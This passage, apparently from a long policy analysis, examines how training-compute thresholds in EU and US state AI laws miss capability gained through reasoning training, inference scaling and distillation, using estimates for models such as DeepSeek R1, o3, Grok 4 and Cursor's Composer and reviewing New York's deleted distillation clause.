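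Epoch AI illustrates the change with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training, the new reasoning methods could match its performance with the same $2 million of post-training and only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it had, and it faced pressure from competitors. Its total spending on computation for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A trigger based on the final training run would therefore have shown a decline while the company as a whole was using more computation.

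### How large post-training has become

Developers soon made reasoning training a substantial part of model training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) estimates that post-training used about 10^26 FLOP, which would make the total about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

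The clearest figures from 2026 come from Cursor. Post-training for Composer 1.5 used more computation than pre-training its base model, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. For Composer 2, an employee said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computation. For Composer 2.5, 85% of the computation went into Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning, according to Cursor's *Composer* page. Cursor's shares include further pre-training on code, so reasoning training alone accounts for less. The figures are also for specialized coding models, which may not be typical of general models.

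Composer 2 and 2.5 are both built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor did not mention this when it released Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that it became known only after Moonshot employees examined the model. Until then, an outsider estimating the total training compute would not have known which earlier training run to add.

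Because 85% of Composer 2.5's training computation came after its base model was trained, its total is about 6.7 times that of the base. The total would therefore pass 10^25 FLOP if the base took more than 1.5 × 10^24. The base, Kimi K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters, so by the 6 × P × D formula it would reach 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP with about 8 trillion training tokens, roughly half as many as V3 used. For Composer 2.5's total to pass 10^26, the base would have needed about 78 trillion tokens. Composer 2.5 is therefore probably above the European threshold and below the American ones.

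### Would the triggers have fired?

Most of these models came out before the rules applied to them, but their estimated totals show how today's thresholds would have sorted them.

| Model | Estimated training total (FLOP) | EU, 10^25 | US states, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | 3.3–3.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| OpenAI o3 | About 1.1 × 10^25 | Only just | No |
| Composer 2.5 | Between 10^25 and 10^26 | Probably | Probably not |
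| Grok 4 | About 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The o3 figure combines Ord's rough estimate of the model's pre-training compute with his illustrative assumption that reinforcement learning added 10%. The figure is so close to the threshold that, given the 30% error the EU allows, the true value could be above or below it.

California and the EU both count reinforcement learning, but their rules give every training operation equal weight. A model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations of pre-training and no reasoning training is therefore above the American threshold, while one with 9 × 10^25 of pre-training and 5 × 10^24 of reasoning training is below it, even though the second is probably much better at mathematics and programming.

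Giving reinforcement learning more weight would not solve this, because the value of each operation changes with how much training is done. In Epoch AI's example, $2 million of post-training with the new methods replaced $180 million of pre-training, which suggests a weight of 90. That weight would give Grok 4 a total of about 9 × 10^27 operations, as if xAI had done 90 times as much pre-training. Yet Ord judges that Grok 4's performance did not improve significantly despite the extra post-training. The right weight would also depend on the subject, since R1 improved far more at mathematics than at repairing software.

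A model that crosses the 10^25 threshold in pre-training does not cross it again during reasoning training, so the compute count does not show when its capability jumps. That jump can happen quickly. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and training R1 took roughly another 80 hours, for a total of less than twelve days. The EU allows two weeks for a notice, so even if the start of reasoning training had required one, DeepSeek could have finished both models before it was due.

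The notice would also have revealed little, because it gives total training compute to only two significant figures. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models took only about 1% more compute to train than their base models, an increase that rounding can hide.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) discusses a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to prohibit pre-training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Counting post-training separately at least makes reasoning training visible. But R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used less than 10^23 FLOP, so only the pre-training limit on its base model would have stopped it. Ord suggests a lower pre-training threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to think at length. This threshold would cover R1, though regulators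 would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify.

### Whether growing budgets will solve the problem

Defenders of thresholds can reply that reasoning training needed little computation only because it was new. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the computation used for it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training computation grew four- to fivefold a year. Such growth could not last much beyond a year, because reasoning training would soon account for most of the computation used in training. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training computation than GPT-4.5. If leading developers have to use that much, their models will cross the thresholds anyway, as Grok 4 did.

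Ord's analysis supports this reply. He compared OpenAI's published charts and found that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as 100 times more computation when the model is used. One reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. It may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on the final answer, whereas in pre-training it can learn from every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this cuts the information gained per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

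This inefficiency hardly mattered while reinforcement learning used little compute. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, raises the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning and pre-training use equal amounts, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase would end the gains that could be had for little extra total compute.

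The evidence for that slope is limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis of its o1 charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Cursor's models also kept improving after post-training had overtaken pre-training. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, up from 61.7% for Composer 2, which shares the same base. Cursor has not published how much computation that improvement took, so the result doesn't refute Ord.

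Even if Ord is right, growing compute budgets will bring only the developers that use the most compute above the threshold. To raise V3's total to 10^25, DeepSeek would have had to do between about 90 and 370 times as much reinforcement learning as it did for R1-Zero, and a company satisfied with R1's abilities would have no reason to do that. Ord's argument works for the most capable models of the day, but it is much weaker for later models that use less compute to reach a level regulators were already worried about.

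### Using a model's extra thinking to train its successor

Ord also describes a way for reasoning to feed back into training. A developer first gives a model much more time to think, which produces better answers but uses more compute. The developer then trains a new model to give those better answers directly. The new model starts from a higher level, and the developer can repeat the process with it.

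DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. Given a position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure used the network thousands of times to look ahead, and so played much better than the network could alone. In each round, the network and search together played 25,000 games against themselves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games.

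After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, its Elo rating levelled off at 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. Without any search, the final network still scored 3,055, the level of a professional player. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) notes that short periods of training brought large improvements, followed by plateaus.

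Go suits this method because the rules determine who won. For language models, mathematics and programming come closest to this, and developers have demonstrated parts of the process in those fields. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 write several solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones and used about 600,000 of them to retrain the V3 base. That is one round of amplification and training, although the resulting model still needs to think at length. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a smaller step. Cursor inserted a hint at the point where the model had gone wrong, then trained the model to behave the same way without the hint. The improvement came from the hint rather than from longer thinking, and Cursor applied the method to coding style and mistaken use of tools, among other things.

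Neither is a long series of rounds like AlphaGo Zero's. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had been seen to use the full process successfully for language models. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla could not determine from public data whether anyone was doing so, but found that the conditions for it were in place. Models had become smaller relative to the computation spent on them, and the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance was falling by a median factor of about 73 a year. Producing large numbers of reasoning examples had therefore become far cheaper.

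The EU's count would include most of this work, since it covers both reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data. The American state laws do not count inference, so a company that runs the amplified model separately to write training examples could argue that only the later training on those examples counts, even though writing them may take most of the computation.

Ord's larger concern is that the EU requires oversight only when a company places a model on the European market. The Commission's guidelines ask for notice earlier, when a company crosses the threshold, but that happens only once, while the process could go through many rounds. A developer that kept the successive models for its own use could get well ahead of anything it had released without having to give notice again.

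## OpenAI o3 and computation spent at the time of use

A model can also become more capable after training through inference scaling, which means using more inference compute on each task to get better results. The training total that the EU and the American states count stays the same however much a customer spends on an answer.

### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to use more computation when answering a question is to let the model reason for longer. It writes out more intermediate steps, so it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Ten times as much reasoning takes at least ten times as much computation.

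A developer can also have the model attempt the task many times and keep the best result. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right answer, which software tests or a proof checker can do reliably. Without such a check, the developer can take the most common answer or have another model choose, but either method can select a wrong one. Extra attempts do not help with a problem that the model never solves.

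Search combines longer reasoning with repeated attempts. The system builds a solution step by step, estimates how promising each partial solution is, and uses more computation on the more promising ones, as AlphaGo Zero did when choosing moves.

### o3 at two budgets

In December 2024, the organization ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for six attempts per puzzle and for 1,024 attempts per puzzle.

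| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The costs are based on $80 per million tokens, the price ARC Prize adopted in a later update. Its table still lists $167 for the public puzzles at six attempts, apparently from an older price. At $80 per million, the token count works out to $22.

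On the semi-private puzzles, using about 172 times as much computation roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the gain came from making more attempts and choosing among them rather than from longer reasoning. This was poor value for money at the time, since ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle.

OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which makes comparisons with earlier models unreliable. This training does not affect the comparison between the two settings, because both used the same model. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025.

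If o3's training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as the rough estimate from Ord's figures suggests, a notice to the European Commission would have included that number for both settings. Adding inference would hardly have changed it. Even if each token took 10^12 operations, which would require 500 billion active parameters at two operations per parameter, all 5.7 billion tokens would take 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.05% of the training estimate. Counting all the inference a model ever does would produce a larger number, but mainly for popular chatbots. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord's first essay on the subject, also objects in principle that thresholds are supposed to identify dangerous models, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how each person used the model.

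### Tests that change only the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the effect on newer models and more practical tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. They used the same basic software for every model, summarized old text when it grew too long, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, they told the model after each submission whether it was right.

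| Test | Usual token budget | Tested budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

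The software tests gained little because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench gained almost nothing even though it started from a tiny budget. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, since a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points without it.

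Extra computation at the time of use helps more on cybersecurity tasks, probably because a model can run an attack and see whether it works. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests that AISI ran alongside the company Irregular. AISI limited each attempt in its own tests to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. An attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60.

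AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports similar results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

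Suppose a company tests such a model at 2.5 million tokens and reports a horizon of 2 hours. The report is accurate, but a customer with a larger token budget can complete tasks seven times as long, so an official who relies on the report will underestimate what the model can do. The official will also underestimate the pace of progress, because newer models make better use of large budgets. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

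### The exchange rate between inference and training

Ord cites research suggesting that ten times more inference compute improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. If C is the training compute, E the value of one tenfold step in inference and n the number of steps, the model performs like one trained with:

C × E^n

Four steps mean 10,000 times more inference. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, they give these results:

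| Value of one tenfold step (E) | Value of four steps | The model performs like one trained with |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5 (the Forethought essay's rule of thumb) | About 630 | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10^28 FLOP |

The result in Ord's example is 10^27, which implies a value of about 5.6 per step. Even the figure in the lowest row is eight times the European threshold, though just under the American one.

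The calculation assumes that each step adds as much as the one before, but the research behind the rate doesn't support that for most tasks. In 2023, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimated that 10 to 100 times more inference could usually replace a tenfold increase in training. It expected 1,000- to 10,000-fold reductions in training compute only where answers are easy to check and a developer can run many attempts, and those reductions would take 100,000 to a million times more inference. Epoch AI had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics. Where answers were hard to check, repeated sampling could replace at most a tenfold increase in training, using about 28 times more inference. Under that limit, the 10^24 model could match a 10^25 model at most.

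Four full steps are therefore plausible for finding a software flaw, which a program can confirm, but implausible for giving medical advice. Combining techniques can extend the range, but Epoch AI expected the total saving to stay at a factor of around 100 to 1,000, because similar techniques interfere with each other.

Newer data show a similar tradeoff for a tenfold reduction in training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared models trained with about 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, the models trained with less compute needed 1.6 million tokens and those trained with more needed 111,300, a ratio of 14. The article reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a ratio of 25, but both ratios are within Epoch AI's range. Counting tokens probably overstates the extra computation needed, since models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use fewer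 operations per token.

Scores also plateaued in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, although models in later periods could generally use more tokens before reaching the plateau. The data cover single runs and exclude the repeated sampling that produced o3's gain.

Cost is another limit, but mostly on everyday use. An answer that normally costs one cent would cost $100 with 10,000 times the inference, and a company with a fixed number of chips could produce only one ten-thousandth as many answers. That matters much less to someone who needs only a few. Ord gives the example of a person seeking information about how to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and says inference scaling increases the number of models good enough for that purpose.

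### Why thresholds still find the strongest models

Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference scaling, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla, writing as a fellow in the technical governance program of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar view, which is not necessarily MIRI's. In Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget.

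One comparison used two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. These ratios are rough because they come from only two or three settings per model, but they are consistent with AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets.

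As with reasoning training, this reply holds for the leading developers but not for weaker models that can still do a particular dangerous thing. Once a well-trained model can find a certain kind of software flaw with little computation at the time of use, a model trained with far less compute may be able to find the same flaw by using more, and nobody has to report that weaker model.

A legislature could lower the training compute threshold to account for inference. If extra inference compute can match the effect of up to 100 times more training compute, the threshold would have to fall to 10^24 operations to cover every model that could perform like one trained with 10^26. That would include DeepSeek's V3 and many weaker models, most of which nobody will ever run with that much inference compute.

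### Testing at a stated budget

A report could instead give the model's capability together with the inference budget used to measure it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, already commits signatories to recognizing that a risk assessment should consider the computing resources available at inference time. Signatories may also use an increase in inference compute as a trigger for additional, lighter tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix requires them to test with methods that match both the model's expected use and the capabilities of people who might misuse it, for example by adjusting inference compute. The institute found examples in company reports, including cyber tests with flexible token limits and weapons-related tests that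 allowed five attempts per question.

These commitments cover only models in the systemic-risk class. They would improve the reports on o3's successors but would not apply to the 10^24 model in Ord's example unless the Commission placed it in that class on its own initiative.

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, and test dangerous capabilities at that budget. But a customer can make a thousand calls and choose among the answers, as OpenAI did with o3, so a per-call limit is a poor guide to what a determined user can achieve. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot control the budget. For these models, Caparelli Piochi proposes disclosure in the documentation.

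McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve that shows performance at a range of budgets. They also give a simple way to tell whether a test stopped too early:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

The result is how many percentage points a tenfold larger budget would add at the current rate. If a model scores 57% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million, the growth is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. The researchers treat anything below 1 as a plateau. On AISI's suite of 71 cyber tasks, all ten models they examined were still above 1 at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

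Such a test need not be expensive. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Longer tasks cost more, because the number of tokens a model needs grows almost in proportion to the time a person would need. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. AISI is trying to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs. If this works, it would make this kind of reporting much more practical.

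### Records kept by inference providers

Usage records are needed to see how much computation somebody bought, because tests only describe what a model could do with a given budget. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) used documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to review twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. The technical foundation for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. These include counting the tokens in each request, identifying the account that sent it, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, and shutting down a deployment.

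Two other methods could be ready within about three years. One would classify work by which parts of a mixture-of-experts model it activates, and the other would run the model inside secure hardware that can confirm what it ran. Cryptographic proofs of inference and hardware certificates for each output need five to ten years of research. Regulating by how much energy each request uses remains speculative.

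"Currently deployable" means only that a company already sells or uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could trust the results. Ansari also rated each mechanism against adversaries with different roles and levels of skill. Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state-level operator that runs the model itself, which controls the records and can falsify them. Most mechanisms work best when the provider is honest and the customer is under suspicion.

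Even then, the records would be hard to interpret. A thousand attempts to break into one system could use the same number of tokens as a thousand routine document summaries. A customer could also divide the work among several accounts or providers. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of retention, while Google keeps its logs for 60 or 90 days. New York's quarterly schedule would therefore be too slow for an official who wanted to inspect the logs behind a summary.

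Somebody would have to read the requests to find out what the computation was for. Ansari points out that monitoring queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Unlike the record of a training run, which concerns a company's chips and data, a query log may contain a patient's symptoms or a lawyer's draft. A regulator could limit the intrusion by collecting only token totals for the largest accounts and requesting content when it had a specific reason, but the totals alone would rarely give it such a reason.

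## New York's deleted distillation clause

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can pick up much of what the teacher learned without repeating the teacher's training, so its own training compute can stay low. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, included a clause meant to cover such models. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 removed the clause.

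### The two texts

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The definition also covered any model made by distilling such a model, if its developer spent more than $5 million on computing. Both costs included only the final training run, at average US cloud prices. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. At that rate, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the distillation clause could cover models below even the European threshold.

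The bill defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Its duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models.

The amended act keeps only the 10^26 threshold. According to the New York State Senate's text, the compute total includes the original training run and any later changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". A new student model is not a changed version of its teacher, so the teacher's training compute does not count toward the student's total. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the distillation clause. The amendment also replaced the spending test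 for large developers with a revenue test.

### The reasons for adding and removing it

Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, said in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, that the clause was largely a response to DeepSeek and that without it the bill would not cover similar models in future. He conceded that even with the clause, the bill would not have covered DeepSeek's first famous model, because the OpenAI model he believed it had learned from was itself below 10^26.

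Hochul's approval message gave a general reason for changing the bill, objecting to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with California's text, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. California's law has no distillation clause, which may be the only reason New York's was deleted. Her spokesperson declined to discuss details. "They just let China off the hook," an anonymous source told Lapowsky.

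Industry had objected to the clause before then. The AI Alliance's *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses* argued that the clause would require an open model's developer to assess the risks of every smaller model that others distilled from it.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

For each token it writes, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary pre-training, the model learns only from the token that actually came next. In the original form of distillation, the developer trains the student to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities, usually by minimizing:

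L = −Σ q(v) × log p(v)

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is". From the original page, the student learns only that "Canberra" comes next. A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%, so the student learns more from each token, including which wrong answers are plausible. To train this way, the developer needs either the teacher's weights or a provider that reveals the probabilities.

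The other form needs only the teacher's written answers. In Senate testimony, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described it as prompting one model to generate training data for another. A developer with an ordinary paid account can send the teacher many questions, collect the answers and fine-tune the student to reproduce them.

An example shows what the thresholds miss. A teacher model with 400 billion active parameters trains on 60 trillion tokens. A student model with 60 billion active parameters then trains on 40 trillion tokens, learning to match the teacher's probabilities throughout.

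| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| Running the teacher over the student's training text | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Training the student | 1.44 × 10^25 |

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model can cut training compute by up to about ten times. At that upper limit, the student performs like a model trained from scratch with 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, the amount used to train the teacher, but the student's own training compute is only a seventh of the American threshold. Adding the compute the teacher used on the student's text brings the total to 4.64 × 10^25 FLOP, still less than half the threshold. The student would need a notice in the EU but no report in New York.

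A tenfold reduction in compute is optimistic. One set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite found that distillation reduced the compute needed by 60%, or a factor of 2.5, which would make the student equivalent to a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

### How much of the teacher survives

DistilBERT, an early model distilled from Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Both models are tiny by current standards.

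DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 has more relevant measurements. The company fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. It also tried reinforcement learning directly on one of them, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
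| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The student performed worse than R1, but far better than the same model trained to reason without R1's examples. A student may acquire less of its teacher's ability in subjects the examples don't cover.

### Who distils from whom

Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones, which are faster and cheaper to run. Epoch AI notes that Meta, for example, trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth. Meta released the two smaller models in April 2025, while Behemoth was still in training. A rule that requires a report at release would not yet have required one on Behemoth.

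Developers can also distil from open-weight models. They can download the teacher model and read its full output probabilities without opening an account or leaving a record with its maker. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry standard, used mostly in post-training. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a US government memorandum accepts that distillation has a legitimate role, including in building open-weight models.

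The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's closed model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI made similar allegations that month in a letter to US lawmakers, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

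Anthropic published larger figures in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives totals for five companies over periods of different lengths, so the last column shows daily averages.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
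| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic made these attributions itself, and its figures are for requests, not for examples that ended up in anyone's training data. The volume would be enough for distillation, since DeepSeek's alleged two weeks of requests come to 15 times the number of examples it used to train the models it distilled from R1. Three US security agencies also accused six Chinese companies on September 8. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents provides evidence that doesn't depend on American companies or agencies. It found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output in training, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

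China's Ministry of Commerce called the US accusations groundless, threatened countermeasures, and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on an earlier accusation in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called that accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

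The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic accepts that it has legitimate uses. The disagreement is about permission, which matters for contracts and trade policy but much less for a reporting rule, because a student model can do the same things whether or not the teacher model's owner agreed.

### Four routes below a threshold

In February 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos described four ways to get more capability without crossing a compute threshold, including distillation. Later rules have closed some of these gaps.

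| Route | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Counted now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Detectable general improvement from about 15% more training compute | Yes |
| Model reuse | Uses an older model to teach a new one | Up to about 10 times less training compute | The teacher's training is not |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | 20–76% less training compute | Largely, because the earlier training counts |
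| Extra inference | Spends more computation on each task | 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 100 times more training | No |

Model reuse also includes kickstarting, in which a student model first imitates a teacher but may later surpass it, and reincarnation, which uses earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning.

To close the distillation gap, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adjusting for the compute saved. With the full tenfold adjustment, a student model trained with more than 10^25 operations would count as exceeding the American threshold. Their cutoff for fine-tuning is outdated, because it would have excluded the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. They would count fine-tuning only if it used more than 15% of the original training compute. They base this on a scaling law which predicts that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's error by 2%, about the smallest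 change they could reliably detect.

### Whether students stay behind

If students always trail their teachers, regulators could concentrate on the teachers, since any dangerous ability would appear first in a model above the threshold. In DeepSeek's results, the student did trail its teacher, R1, by 7 and 9 points.

The lag of open-weight models roughly indicates how much time that would provide. DeepSeek released R1's weights four months after OpenAI announced o1. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. This lag is an imperfect measure of distillation, because open-weight developers also do their own research and some have fewer chips. But New York requires summaries on internal use every three months, so at that lag an official might have read only one before anyone could download a model with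 similar abilities.

A student model can also catch up with its teacher if its developer combines several teachers, or continues with reinforcement learning once imitation stops helping. The claim that students lag behind their teachers is reasonable for general ability at the time of distillation, but less reasonable for a student that continues to be trained in one subject.

### What the clause would have caught

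The student in the worked example would have cost about $10 million at Heim and Koessler's price, so the original act would have treated it as a frontier model. The act would probably not have covered models made by cheaper methods. For example, fine-tuning that student on 20 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes 7.2 × 10^21 operations, which cost about $5,000. If "final training run" meant only the fine-tuning, the cost would be a thousandth of the cutoff.

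The $100 million test was a bigger obstacle. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training at about $6 million. At that price, a company that made only distilled models would have had to make 17 before the act applied to it. The clause also required the teacher model to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI's o3 probably was not. "They just let China off the hook" is therefore too strong, although a company as large as Alibaba might well have met the $100 million test.

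The clause would also have been hard to enforce. An official would first have had to show that distillation took place. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check whether a developer had used distillation to stay below a threshold. A provider can search its own logs for suspicious accounts, but Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that conversations bought from third parties are much harder to trace. The definition also required the teacher to be larger than the student, and developers often keep the size of closed models secret.

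The bill also gave no test or margin for "similar or equivalent capabilities". R1's student reached 91% of its teacher's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA Diamond, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that is similar. A regulator could run both models on the same dangerous tasks with the same tools and number of tokens, but someone would have to run these tests before knowing whether the law applied. The act would have worked better if it had presumed that any student above the cost cutoff was covered unless its developer showed that it fell well short of the teacher, much as the EU does for models above 10^25 FLOP.

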